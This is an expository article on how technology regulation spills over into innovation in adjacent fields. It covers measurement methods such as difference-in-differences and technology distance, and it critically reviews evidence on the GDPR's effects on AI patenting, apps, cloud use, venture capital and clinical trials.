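# Spillover effects of technology regulation on innovation in adjacent fields

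## What a regulatory spillover is and how economists measure one

Governments usually write a rule with one technology or activity in mind, such as a class of drugs, a pesticide or a way of handling personal data. But technologies share materials, laboratories, staff, investors and legal categories, so a rule for one can change how much work people do on another. Economists call this effect a spillover, though they more often use the word for the benefit one firm gets from another firm's research. The two senses are related because the ties that let knowledge pass between firms also carry the effects of rules.

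Plastic bag bans show the basic pattern. Local governments in California banned the thin carryout bags that shops gave away, and *Bag leakage* (2019) examines how shoppers responded. The bans removed 40 million pounds of carryout bags, but purchases of trash bags rose by 12 million pounds because many people had been lining their bins with the free bags. Sales of small trash bags, the most similar to grocery bags, rose by 120%, medium ones by 64% and tall ones by only 6%.

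The fall in carryout bags is the *direct effect*, the change a rule causes in the technology or activity it targets. The rise in trash bags is the *spillover*, the change the same rule causes in something it does not target. Trash bags count here as an *adjacent field*, meaning a field with some link to the regulated one, such as a similar technique, shared inputs, or the same suppliers, customers, firms or researchers. Counting only carryout bags puts the plastic saved at 40 million pounds instead of 28 million.

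*Redirection* is a shift of innovative effort from one kind of technology to another, as when a bag maker's engineers stop working on thin bags and start designing thick ones. *Relocation* means moving the same work to a place with a different law, as when the company moves its thin-bag laboratory to a state without a ban. Neither reduces total innovation, but redirection looks like a decline in data for a single field, and relocation looks like one in data for a single state.

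### Five channels

*Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation* (McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues, 2020), a review for the British government, sorts the ways a rule can change a firm's behaviour into compliance costs, incentives, market conditions, the money and skills available to the firm, and the signal the rule gives about what is desirable. These categories explain what happens inside a firm once a rule reaches it. To explain a spillover, economists must first work out how the rule reaches a firm it was not meant to regulate.

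Sometimes a rule's wording covers an adjacent field. Every rule has a *trigger*, the feature that brings something under it, such as a technique, a use or a size. A safety rule written for hobby drones but applying to every unmanned aircraft above a certain weight also binds an engineer developing one to inspect bridges. The engineer bears the full cost of compliance, as the hobbyist does, for a risk the legislature may never have considered.

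A rule can also raise the cost of a *shared input* that several fields use, such as a material, a dataset or computing power. The neighbouring field has no new legal duty, but its supplier charges more, or stops selling because one group of customers has become too risky to serve. Spillovers through inputs can also be positive. For example, a price cap on an input gives buyers more reason to build on it, though the supplier has less reason to improve it.

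Legal uncertainty can affect innovation by making firms and investors cautious. In August 2008 a US appeals court narrowed film studios' copyright protection in a case about the cable company Cablevision, which wanted to store its customers' television recordings on its own machines. Cloud computing firms were not parties to the case, but they also kept copies of customers' files on their own servers, and the ruling eased doubts about whether that was lawful. *Lost in the Clouds* (2015) compares venture capital investment in such firms in the United States and in Europe, where French and German courts had taken the opposite view. Investment shifted in the direction of the rulings by an economically significant amount. Some care is needed because a trade association for computer and communications firms paid for earlier research on the same ruling. The mechanism is still plausible, and it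 fits McEntaggart and colleagues' observation that a rule sometimes acts directly on lenders and venture funds and reaches businesses only through them.

Effort can move to unregulated substitutes. According to a Cato Institute brief, a 2015 Chicago ordinance banned plastic bags less than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) thick. Shops began giving out thicker plastic bags for free, and in 2017 the city replaced the ban with a seven-cent tax on disposable bags of every thickness. Inventors respond to numerical cutoffs like this one, called *thresholds*, much as shops do. They also respond to rewards, so patent law can lead firms to favour work they can patent over work they cannot.

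The last channel is research moving abroad, or at least across a border. The cleanest evidence comes from a subsidy, the research tax credits that many US states offer. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2008) finds that the credits raise research spending inside the state that offers them, but nearly all of the increase comes out of other states. In the later published version, which covers 1981 to 2004, a 1% fall in the cost of doing research in a state raises research there by about 2.5% in the long run, while a 1% fall in the cost elsewhere lowers it by about 2.5%, so the two effects cancel. If a tax credit can draw research across a state line, a costly rule can presumably drive it away, though moving between countries is harder than moving between states.

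Economists have seldom studied these channels, so it is unclear how often each one matters. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review for Britain's innovation agency, found that most studies cover one type of rule in one well-established sector, typically environmental rules in manufacturing or drug rules in pharmaceuticals, and that few examine wider effects. Even the direct effects are unsettled. Blind (2012) surveyed the earlier literature and found that results varied by rule, sector, firm and time horizon, and that most quantitative studies could not separate a change in the law from a change in its enforcement. The most recent review, *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), concludes that the effect depends on the circumstances and the design of the rule. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, although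 the review rejects deregulation as a general remedy.

### Difference-in-differences

Most of the numerical evidence on regulation and innovation comes from *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Researchers cannot observe what the affected firms would have done without the rule, so they estimate it from the unaffected firms.

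If a group of affected firms filed 100 patents a year before a rule and 90 after it, while the comparison firms went from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 patents a year. The method assumes that the affected firms would also have reached 110 without the rule, so it compares their 90 patents with 110. A simple before-and-after count would give a loss of 10.

That reasoning is the *parallel trends* assumption, and the data can never confirm it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. This offers only limited reassurance, because similar earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold, as *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) explains. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*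 (2022), a guide to recent methods, recommends plotting the gap between the groups in each period, working out whether the check could have detected a worrying divergence, and reporting how large a violation would overturn the result.

The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the comparison firms are larger and go from 200 patents to 220. In counts, they gained 20, so the affected firms should have reached 120 and the rule reduced their patents by 30. In percentages, they gained 10%, so the affected firms should have reached 110 and the rule reduced their patents by 20. Trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on the other, which is the central complaint in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025). Innovation data are especially prone to this problem because a few firms file thousands of patents and most file hardly any.

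### When the comparison group is affected too

All of this assumes that the rule leaves the comparison firms alone. In a study of spillovers, that is the very thing in doubt.

In the original example, the rule might also have reduced the comparison firms' patents by 5, for instance by making a shared material more expensive. Both groups would then have reached 115 patents without the rule. The true direct effect is minus 25, but the estimate is still minus 20 and leaves out the 5 patents the comparison firms lost. The total loss is 30 patents, and the estimate captures two thirds of it.

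Suppose instead that 5 patents' worth of work moved from the affected firms to the comparison firms. Without the rule, both groups would have reached 105. The affected firms lost 15 and the comparison firms gained 5, so the net loss is 10, half the estimated loss of 20. The distortion is greater for the research tax credits, where comparing states with and without them would show a large effect from a policy that hardly changes the national total.

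Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that, in general, a spillover onto the comparison group pushes the estimate in the direction opposite to the spillover's sign. A beneficial programme looks weaker than it is if neighbours also benefit, and a harmful rule looks milder if they also suffer. Butts's example is the dispute over Empowerment Zones, a federal scheme that rewarded businesses for locating in poor American neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues (2013) compared the zones with areas that had qualified but were not chosen, most of them far away, and found significant falls in poverty. Neumark and Kolko (2010) compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results can be right if the zones also helped the areas just outside them.

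Butts's remedy is to sort the comparison units into bands by their distance from the treated ones, such as 0 to 20 miles, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60. The most distant units serve as the clean comparison, and the difference between them and each nearer band is an estimate of the spillover at that range. Distance can also be position in a supply chain or network, which makes the approach useful for studying technologies. The method needs some units that the rule does not affect at all, so it fails when a shock affects the whole economy.

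Other designs have the same problem. The *synthetic control* method compares the regulated unit with a weighted average of several units the rule doesn't cover, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the regulated unit in the years before the rule. But the units that track it best are often those most closely related to it, which are also the most likely to be affected by the spillover. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) includes simulations in which the method puts heavy weight on such units, so its bias can be considerably larger than that of difference-in-differences.

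Markets create a further problem, because firms that never deal with one another can still affect each other through prices. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, analyze an industry in which some producers become more productive and their extra output lowers the price for everybody. In a made-up example, 100 farms each sell 100 tonnes of grain at $10 a tonne. Half of them get a better fertilizer and grow 120 tonnes, and the price drops to $8. Farms with the fertilizer now take in $960 and the others $800, so a difference-in-differences estimate shows a gain of $160 from the fertilizer, even though each farm that used it takes in $40 less than before. Comparing firms bound by a rule with exempt rivals can mislead in a similar way, because the rivals pick up customers or better prices and the gap between the groups combines their gain with the harm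 to the regulated firms.

Often a rule affects every group to some degree, so researchers compare firms or fields by *exposure*, meaning how strongly the rule affects each of them. They measure exposure before the rule takes effect, because firms may change their business to avoid it. A good study also tests directly whether the rule affected its comparison group, as one study of medical device rules did.

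### Which fields are close

Sorting fields by distance requires a measure of the distance between technologies. The standard one goes back to Jaffe (1986), *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*. Patent offices assign each patent to a technical class. Jaffe's method represents each firm as a vector of the shares of its patents in each class, then takes the cosine of the angle between two firms' vectors. The result is 1 when two firms spread their patents identically across classes and 0 when they have no class in common.

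With two classes, sensors and coatings, the sum fits on one line. Firm A has 80% of its patents in sensors and 20% in coatings, and firm B has 60% and 40%. Multiply the shares class by class and add them, then divide by the lengths of the two lines:

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.6² + 0.4²)) = 0.56 ÷ 0.595 ≈ 0.94

A third firm that patents only coatings scores 0.24 against firm A. The score does not depend on a firm's size, so a start-up with five patents can be rated very close to a much larger firm.

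Jaffe found that a firm's research was more productive when its technological neighbours did more research, but that the neighbours' research also lowered the profits and market value of firms that did little of their own. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated these two effects by adding a second measure of distance between firms, based on the industries in which they sell. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel were all close in technology, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors. Using data on US firms from 1981 to 2001, and changes in research tax rules to identify cause and effect, they estimated that research returned 38% to society and 20% to the firm that paid for it. So a rule that cuts one firm's research probably harms its technological neighbours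 and may help its competitors. A comparison group that contains both sorts of firm will mix the two effects.

Patent classes don't capture some of the links between fields that matter for spillovers. A heart valve maker and a cable insulation maker may share no patent class but buy the same polymer, so a rule on that polymer would affect both.

They also fit poorly with what the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called a *general-purpose technology* in the 1990s. Such a technology, like the steam engine, the electric motor or the semiconductor, is used in many sectors, keeps improving for a long time, and makes research in those sectors more productive. Better chips make it worthwhile to design new medical scanners, and demand for those scanners in turn makes it worthwhile to improve the chips. A rule on a general-purpose technology can therefore slow otherwise unrelated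 fields. A rule on one important application can also reduce the incentive to improve the technology, which slightly hurts every other application.

### What the measures count

Innovation has no direct gauge, so each study picks a trace that innovation leaves behind.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions, with field, place, date and citations | Trade secrets, much software, anything a firm chooses not to file |
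| Clinical trials | Medical products on the way to use, by disease and country | Early laboratory work and everything outside medicine |
| Scientific papers | Open research, by field and institution | Most work inside companies |
| Research spending | Effort, including effort that fails | What the money produced, and often which project got it |
| Start-up entry | New firms trying new ideas | New work inside existing firms |
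| Venture deals | Investors' expectations, within months | Projects that firms or governments fund themselves |

Patents dominate the literature because they are public, detailed and cover decades. *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity* (1986), an early survey, links patent counts to research spending and to firms' stock market value. A raw count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a breakthrough, so Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, looked at how often later patents cite each one. Citations take years to build up, so they are of little use for judging a recent rule. Venture deals respond much faster, and several studies of European privacy law rely on them, but interest rates and investment fashions also affect them.

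A rule can also change how much innovation is recorded without changing the research itself. Bloom and colleagues show that when filing is costly, a firm may file more patents just because its competitors are doing more research. A disclosure rule might likewise push firms from secrecy to patents, or the reverse. The case for a real change is much stronger when two different kinds of measure, such as trials and research spending, move together.

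These measures do not show whether the lost research was worth having. A ban on a toxic additive should reduce research on that additive, so a 30% fall in the relevant patents would mean the rule was working as intended. Some research mostly moves customers from one firm to another, which Bloom and colleagues separate out as the business-stealing effect, and society loses less than the firm does when that research stops. Spillovers differ because nobody decided that the research in the adjacent field was harmful, so there is less reason to suppose that the legislature meant to accept its loss. Even so, the adjacent field may carry the same hazard as the target, in which case a rule that reduces research in both has done some good by accident. Judging that takes evidence about the hazard, which patent counts do not provide.

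## European privacy law and the direction of AI and software development

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, in 2016, and the law has applied since May 2018. It governs the use of personal data, which banks, hospitals, software companies and AI laboratories all need, so it is a large test of what happens when a rule makes a shared input harder to use.

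An organisation that processes personal data must have a legal basis, such as the person's consent. It must state its purpose in advance, keep to it, and strip out identifying detail that the purpose does not require. People can ask to see their data, move it to another provider or have it erased. The organisation must also assess serious risks, report breaches and keep records that prove its compliance. Fines run up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties extend a 1995 European directive, as Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, so the 2018 shock came more from penalties and paperwork than from new principles.

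The GDPR sets general principles rather than banning particular uses of data, and each organisation has to work out how these principles apply to its own case. In theory this leaves firms room to experiment. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the empirical research, judge that in practice it has produced more paralysis than flexibility. They cite surveys by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in which almost 80% of companies had not fully implemented the law six years after it took effect.

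### A trigger much wider than online tracking

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, so it covers far more than the online advertising and tracking cookies that feature in much of the public debate about privacy. Very little modern research avoids personal data entirely. Even a laboratory that works only on chemicals keeps a log of who enters, and makers of industrial robots need recordings of people working beside the machines. At one European public institution, economists who wanted to collect prices from shopping websites had to limit what they gathered, which left them with poorer data, because the product reviews on the same pages might contain personal information.

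Online tracking changed rather little. Before the law took effect, European news and media websites set about 87 third-party cookies on each European visitor's device. The number fell to about 32 just afterwards, then rose to about 58. Across European websites generally, the use of outside web technology fell by about 15% but had largely recovered by the end of 2018. Martin and von Grafenstein attribute the recovery partly to consent pop-ups, which steer people towards agreeing, and partly to regulators who tolerated them.

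The law was written for all handling of personal data, so these changes in tracking are direct effects. Its influence on which AI methods inventors pursue, which apps exist and where investors put money is a spillover. The spillover could be large even though the direct effect was modest, because the firms that found ways to keep tracking were mostly ones that people already dealt with. In one study of a well-known company with long-standing customers, 72% agreed to some data collection, but only 4.7% agreed to share their location and 3.5% to let the company pass data to third parties. A start-up that does not yet have customers depends on that kind of third-party data.

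### AI patents

AI is a natural place to look for redirection because some AI methods need far more data than others. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) classified AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 as data-intensive or data-saving. Data-intensive methods include deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples. Data-saving methods include hand-written rules, Bayesian statistics, synthetic data, and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another. AI worldwide moved strongly towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s. Frey and colleagues asked whether applicants with more exposure to EU markets moved differently after the GDPR.

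The GDPR shifted AI patenting slightly toward methods that use less data. EU-based applicants increased their data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and cut their data-intensive ones by 1.5 points, according to a study quoted in the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* For all exposed applicants, the shift was about 1%. EU firms' total AI patenting fell by 1.1%, established firms strengthened their position, and American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving methods.

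Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, compared EU members with countries that had weaker privacy laws and found a much bigger fall. They estimated that the GDPR reduced the affected countries' annual AI patents by 10.8%.

| | Frey and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units compared | Patent applicants, by exposure to EU markets | Countries, inside and outside the EU |
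| Patents | Applications from 57 countries | US patent office data for 48 countries |
| Years covered | 2010–2021 | 2000–2019 |
| Effect dated from | 2018 | 2011 |
| Fall in AI patents | 1.1% for EU firms | 10.8% for EU countries |

The start date probably matters most. Yoon and colleagues chose 2011 because the EU's data protection supervisor set out its approach to reform that year, and they argue that inventors adjust when they expect a new law. The EU proposed the GDPR a year later, and fines under it became possible only in 2018. If inventors did react that early, Frey and colleagues' pre-GDPR years already include much of the reaction, and their estimate is too small. If inventors did not, Yoon and colleagues' larger estimate includes the effects of everything else that separated Europe from the United States and China after 2011, a period when deep learning took off.

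Yoon and colleagues tried 2016 and 2018 as alternative start dates, and the effect held. But this check does not establish when the gap opened or why, because a gap that opened in 2011 for any reason would still appear in a comparison of the years before 2018 with the years after it.

The unit of comparison could also widen the difference. A country's total falls when start-ups never get going or researchers leave, and a comparison among active applicants is likely to miss both effects. The country comparison also counts any relocated patent twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in another. The comparison group in both studies includes American firms that serve European customers and are therefore subject to the GDPR. Frey and colleagues can use this because they measure exposure to EU markets, but a comparison of countries treats these firms as unaffected.

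The 10.8% figure slightly overstates the estimated fall in AI patents. Yoon and colleagues estimate changes in the logarithm of patent counts, where a coefficient of −0.108 means a fall of about 10.2%. Reading coefficients directly as percentages also leads them to report that EU countries with low scores for "indulgence", one of six measures of national culture in the study, produced about 103% fewer AI patents than unaffected countries. That is impossible, and the coefficient of −1.029 corresponds to a fall of about 64%. The estimated effect of the GDPR ranges from a very large loss to a very large gain depending on which cultural score they vary, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the average.

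Frey and colleagues have the more convincing comparison, so EU patenting probably fell by closer to 1% than 10%, unless the early reaction was real. A student thesis by Rydfors, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, found no significant effect when comparing Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel. With only five countries, it could easily have missed a 1% effect. Yoon and colleagues also excluded Israel from their own comparison because its privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR.

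Even the larger estimate would explain little of Europe's weakness in AI. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, reports that Europe's combined portfolio is smaller than Japan's. Adding back a tenth would not bring it close to the portfolios of China, which leads in number of patents, or the United States, which leads in citations. The data in both GDPR studies also end before the boom in large language models, which companies train on enormous quantities of internet text, much of it about people. The law may therefore conflict more with the technology now than it did in the period studied.

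### Apps and cloud storage

The most dramatic estimate comes from Janssen and colleagues (2022), who studied Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy, reports that the same study found that apps launched after the law had about a quarter more users each on average and that apps became somewhat less intrusive. These findings are consistent with the law having deterred many small experiments, including some of little value.

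Martin and von Grafenstein relay a critique of this estimate. At about the same time, Google had changed its review process for reasons unrelated to privacy and was deliberately removing low-quality apps. Europe accounted for less than 18% of the store's app revenue, which makes it a weak reason for developers around the world to withdraw a third of all apps. The strongest objection is that Apple's store showed no comparable withdrawal, although the GDPR applies equally to apps on iPhones. A developer who had to abandon an app on one platform because of European law should usually have had to abandon it on the other. Some of the fall in entry may still be due to the GDPR, but the estimate can't be used to tell how much.

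Demirer and colleagues compared data storage and computing among European and American customers of one global cloud provider. By 2020 the European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than the American firms, relative to the trends before the GDPR. European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American use grew faster. Because the gap was larger for storage than for computing, Demirer and colleagues inferred that the law had made data more expensive relative to computing, and they estimated that the cost of data had risen by 20%.

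Martin and von Grafenstein reject that inference. The GDPR regulates data processing, which legally includes both computation and storage, so they see no reason why storage should have become more expensive relative to computing. They also doubt that firms experience the law as a small increase in cost. Companies instead describe uncertainty about whether they may use the data at all.

The pattern across industries also looks odd. Manufacturers cut back most, with 40% less storage and 32% less computing, while software and service firms cut back much less, although they presumably handle more personal data. Manufacturers that make little use of their customer records may be able to comply easily by deleting them, while software companies whose products depend on such records cannot. But this would not explain why manufacturers also cut their computing by nearly a third. The AI boom is a more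 serious rival explanation, because AI investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe. American firms would have pulled ahead in cloud use even without the GDPR. The study shows a real divergence, but it is hard to say how much of it the GDPR caused.

### Investors and new products

According to Silicon Continent, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell after May 2018 by 26.1% relative to the United States and by 34.2% relative to the rest of the world. The fall was greater for young companies and those that relied on data. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise three related studies, which found falls of roughly 22% to 25% in the number of deals and up to 33.8% in their average size.

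These are relative falls, since European venture investment kept growing until 2021. As with the cloud study, the AI boom makes these estimates harder to interpret, because it drew investors towards American companies. The fall came mainly from American investors doing fewer European deals. If they put the same money into start-ups at home, the estimate counts those deals twice too and overstates Europe's loss.

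Kircher and Foerderer (2021) found that American start-ups active in the EU also attracted less venture capital after the GDPR. Because these companies are in the American market and have American investors, the general strength of that market cannot easily explain their loss. The result supports the view that investors marked down companies subject to the law. It also means that the American comparison group in the other studies contained some affected firms, which biases those estimates towards understating the harm. Nobody has established whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, which comes from the strength of the American market. The GDPR probably reduced investment, but the estimate of a quarter seems less secure.

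Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used the German innovation survey from 2011 to 2020 to measure how much of firms' revenue came from new products. Almost every German firm handles some personal data, so there is no ordinary control group, but many firms develop products such as chemicals or machine parts without using personal data. The researchers asked managers whether data protection rules had helped or hindered their firm's innovation, and matched firms that reported an effect with similar firms that reported none.

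The affected firms' total innovation output did not change significantly, but its mix did. Revenue from incremental innovations (products new to the firm but already on the market) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while revenue from radical innovations (products new to the market) fell by 0.9. Small and young firms drove the change, along with service companies and those selling to other businesses. Blind and colleagues suggest that the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which showed them ways to improve existing products, but used up resources they would otherwise have spent on entirely new ones.

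The method's weak point is that managers chose which group their own firm belonged to after the law already existed. A manager whose ambitious project had just failed might well blame the GDPR, which would put a firm with falling sales from radical innovations into the affected group for reasons unrelated to privacy. Blind and colleagues fairly argue that managers know best what constrains them and that outsiders cannot observe how a firm uses data, but neither point removes the bias.

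Martin and von Grafenstein offer another explanation for the rise in incremental innovation. Firms had to redesign existing products to comply, and many of the redesigns would count as new products in a survey without being worth more to customers. They note that even firms that said the GDPR had obstructed innovation sold 1.6% more incremental products. If they are right, part of the apparent redirection of innovation is just compliance work.

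*Uncertainty and Investments in Data and RD* (2025) studies Italian firms between 2002 and 2024. It uses the GDPR as an *instrument*, an outside event that changed firms' investment in data and so lets researchers estimate how that investment affects research. More investment in data led to more investment in research, and research raised productivity only in firms that used data intensively. A rule that discouraged data collection would therefore also discourage research, even in projects that contained no personal data. The method requires the GDPR to have affected research only through data. Legal fees and management time could also have affected research directly, in which case the estimate would combine both effects.

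### Where the law helped

Regulations that are hard to comply with create demand for products that make compliance easier. Since the mid-2010s, mainly because of the GDPR, an industry has grown up around software that records consents, maps where companies store personal data and handles erasure requests. Several of its firms have reached valuations above $1 billion, and most of the successful ones are American. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to demand in North America, where companies adopted European standards for their worldwide operations, and to fragmented markets and scarce venture capital in Europe. The spillover was positive, but much of it occurred outside Europe, which bore the costs of the regulation.

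More ambitious tools let firms compute on data without seeing it, for example by keeping it encrypted throughout. These tools would loosen the constraint that privacy law places on data use, rather than document compliance with it. Apart from synthetic data, they have found few buyers despite considerable technical progress.

Compliance may also have prepared some companies for AI. Cao and Kretschmer (2025) studied major American financial corporations and measured their exposure to the GDPR by their share of the European market. Five years after the law took effect, the more exposed companies had invested more in machine learning and produced more AI innovations that raised revenue. The proposed mechanism is plausible, because an AI system needs consistent, well-labelled data held in one place, and so does a company that has to find and delete any customer's records on request. The GDPR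 forced companies to carry out this reorganisation, which they otherwise put off because it is expensive and disruptive.

The sample was 11 companies, all among the richest in the world. Large international banks differ from domestic ones in many ways besides their contact with European law, and such a small sample makes it hard to separate the effects of those differences. Unlike European firms, the sampled companies could also reorganise their data to European standards and then exploit it under looser American rules. Research on California's privacy law suggests that the gains go to companies that already hold data. After the law passed, makers of voice-controlled AI products that had large stores of their own data improved their customer satisfaction and financial performance more than rivals that had to buy data. The GDPR restricts obtaining data more strictly than the California law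 does.

### Two opposite verdicts

Martin and von Grafenstein began their review expecting to find modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR is, on balance, significantly harming innovation in Europe. They dismiss the app and cloud studies, and most of the remaining estimates are small, so their conclusion depends heavily on surveys. In Bitkom's annual surveys since 2020, between 56% and 100% of responding German companies said that the GDPR had caused an innovation project to fail or stopped them from trying one in the previous 12 months. In 2024, 52% said it obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier.

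Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, and its surveys do not measure how valuable the lost projects were. The figure for failed or abandoned projects was 14% in 2019, and a jump to at least 56% in one year, with no change in the law, is hard to take literally. Surveys by ZEW, a German economic research institute, point in the same direction with lower numbers. In 2024, 24% of information-economy firms said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. This upward trend is the most worrying part of the evidence, because the econometric studies mostly end around 2021 and would have missed any harm that builds up over time.

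Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. They examine the GDPR, the EU's climate package and its AI Act, and find that EU patenting did not decline in absolute terms after any of them. But in a growing field, this test can miss substantial harm, since a law could eliminate a fifth of Europe's potential growth and still leave patents rising every year.

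Their test of the GDPR also concerns a special case, patents in computer security and cryptography, where privacy technology is concentrated. The law created demand for this technology, so if it stimulated invention anywhere, it should have done so in these classes. Yet the raw count of EU patents in them grew by 22.6% between 2015–17 and 2019–22, compared with 47.4% in the United States and 40.4% in the rest of the world.

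Tomić and Dragičević then count only patents they regard as high quality, and the result reverses, with growth of 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. They conclude that the law reduced weak filings and left serious invention intact. However, they select patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which measures international teamwork as much as quality. Their filter includes a patent by inventors from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands but excludes one by inventors from California, Texas and Massachusetts. If cooperation within Europe grew after 2018 for reasons unrelated to the law, it would appear in their results as growth in high-quality patents.

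They also built a synthetic control for the EU from a weighted average of the United States (70%) and Japan (30%). The EU's privacy-technology share ended up 4.6 percentage points below it. When they repeated the calculation for each of the 11 comparison countries, as though it had adopted the GDPR, two showed even larger falls, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.25). The result is weak evidence that the GDPR did harm, and even weaker evidence that it did not. Their checks raised a concern about parallel trends in the GDPR case as well. As in most GDPR research, the comparison is also imperfect, because American firms with European customers have to obey the law and Japan has strict privacy rules of its own.

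The paper finds that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending, but it measures regulation with an OECD index of barriers to competition in product markets, which does not score privacy law. The paper's spending data are more useful. European businesses' research spending in digital services stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible break in 2018. These figures rule out a collapse but not a loss of 10%, which would move a ratio of 16% to about 14.4%, a change smaller than the ratio's range over the period.

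The paper's AI figures are also hard to reconcile with the larger estimates of harm. At the European Patent Office, core AI patents from the EU grew by 97.9% between 2016–20 and 2021, while American ones grew by 78.6%. The comparison cannot isolate the GDPR's effect, because it was designed to test the AI Act and its earlier period includes years before and after the GDPR took effect. But a 10% loss of European AI patents that appears in American patent data should also appear to some degree in European data, unless inventors in each region increasingly favoured their home patent office.

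The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither has evidence of a large fall in total innovation. The better studies point to a modest loss in AI patenting and investment and a small shift towards safer products, with young firms worst affected. Martin and von Grafenstein are right that small annual losses could compound, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

### Proposals to change the law

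Martin and von Grafenstein agree on the harm but disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, wants lawmakers to cut the substantive restrictions on collecting, using and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, replies that the law already allows most of what researchers want. For example, it presumes that research, including research by private companies, is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. Von Grafenstein attributes the damage to uncertainty and very cautious national compliance cultures, particularly in Germany, and argues that clearer procedures would help more than weaker rules. If this is right, some of the measured spillover comes from how the law is applied, and changing what triggers the law would not remove that part.

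The European Commission's proposed reform package, the Digital Omnibus, tried to change when the GDPR applies. Its draft would have defined personal data relative to whoever holds them, so the same records could be personal data for a hospital that can identify the patients but not for a company that cannot. This would have taken many uses of data outside the GDPR. According to CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the redefinition had failed as of June 2026, following a joint opinion by the EU's two data protection bodies. The package also included changes to the rules on sensitive data, such as health records, and a plan to move the separate law on cookies into the more flexible GDPR.

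CERRE, a Brussels think tank, argues that reformers should keep the basic concepts of European privacy law and adjust the mechanisms around them. The right to erasure shows how hard this will be for AI. A company can delete a row from a database, but what a trained model has learned from one person's data is spread across a vast number of parameters, with no single entry to remove. CERRE concludes that companies cannot wait until after training to comply with the right.

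## European privacy law and clinical drug trials

Drug trials are probably the clearest test of whether the GDPR spilled over into other fields through a shared input, personal data, because companies cannot run a trial without collecting detailed information about patients. Phase I checks a drug's safety in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for signs that it works in perhaps a few hundred, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, cites an industry survey that found these phases took up 48.4% of drug companies' research spending. A rule that makes patient data harder to use therefore affects about half of the industry's research budget.

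### Health data and the research allowances

Article 9 of the GDPR puts health and genetic data in a special category and prohibits anyone from processing it unless an exception on a fixed list applies, as Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center explains in *The EU's GDPR in the Health Care Context* (2018). Ordinary personal data, such as a customer's address, needs a legal basis but is not subject to this ban. Removing patients' names from trial records does not usually exempt them. Sponsors normally receive records under a code number while the hospital keeps the key, and regulators have generally treated coded records as personal data because someone can still match them to a patient.

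On paper, the law appears to accommodate drug trials well. Its exceptions include scientific research and the patient's explicit consent. Researchers, including those at private companies, may sometimes refuse patients' requests to see or correct their data.

In practice the allowances depend heavily on national law. *You Can't Have AI Both Ways*, an article on health data, attributes this to political compromises during the drafting. It lists several matters on which each member state may set its own rules, including what counts as adequate coding of records and which further restrictions apply to sensitive data. A trial with hospitals in eight countries may therefore face eight versions of the same allowance.

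Regulators also disagreed with the industry about consent. Many sponsors had assumed that patients who agreed to join a trial could also consent to the use of their data. In early 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, took a restrictive view of such consent, partly because a sick person may not feel free to refuse. The law firm WilmerHale warned in *Data Protection Rules Could Seriously Impede Clinical Trials in Europe* (2019) that many sponsors might have to change their approach. Oliveri, Elkwood and Poche report in *Compliance Considerations for GDPR Consent in Biotech Clinical Research* (2026) that national views on the right legal basis still differ. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would clarify some of these rules.

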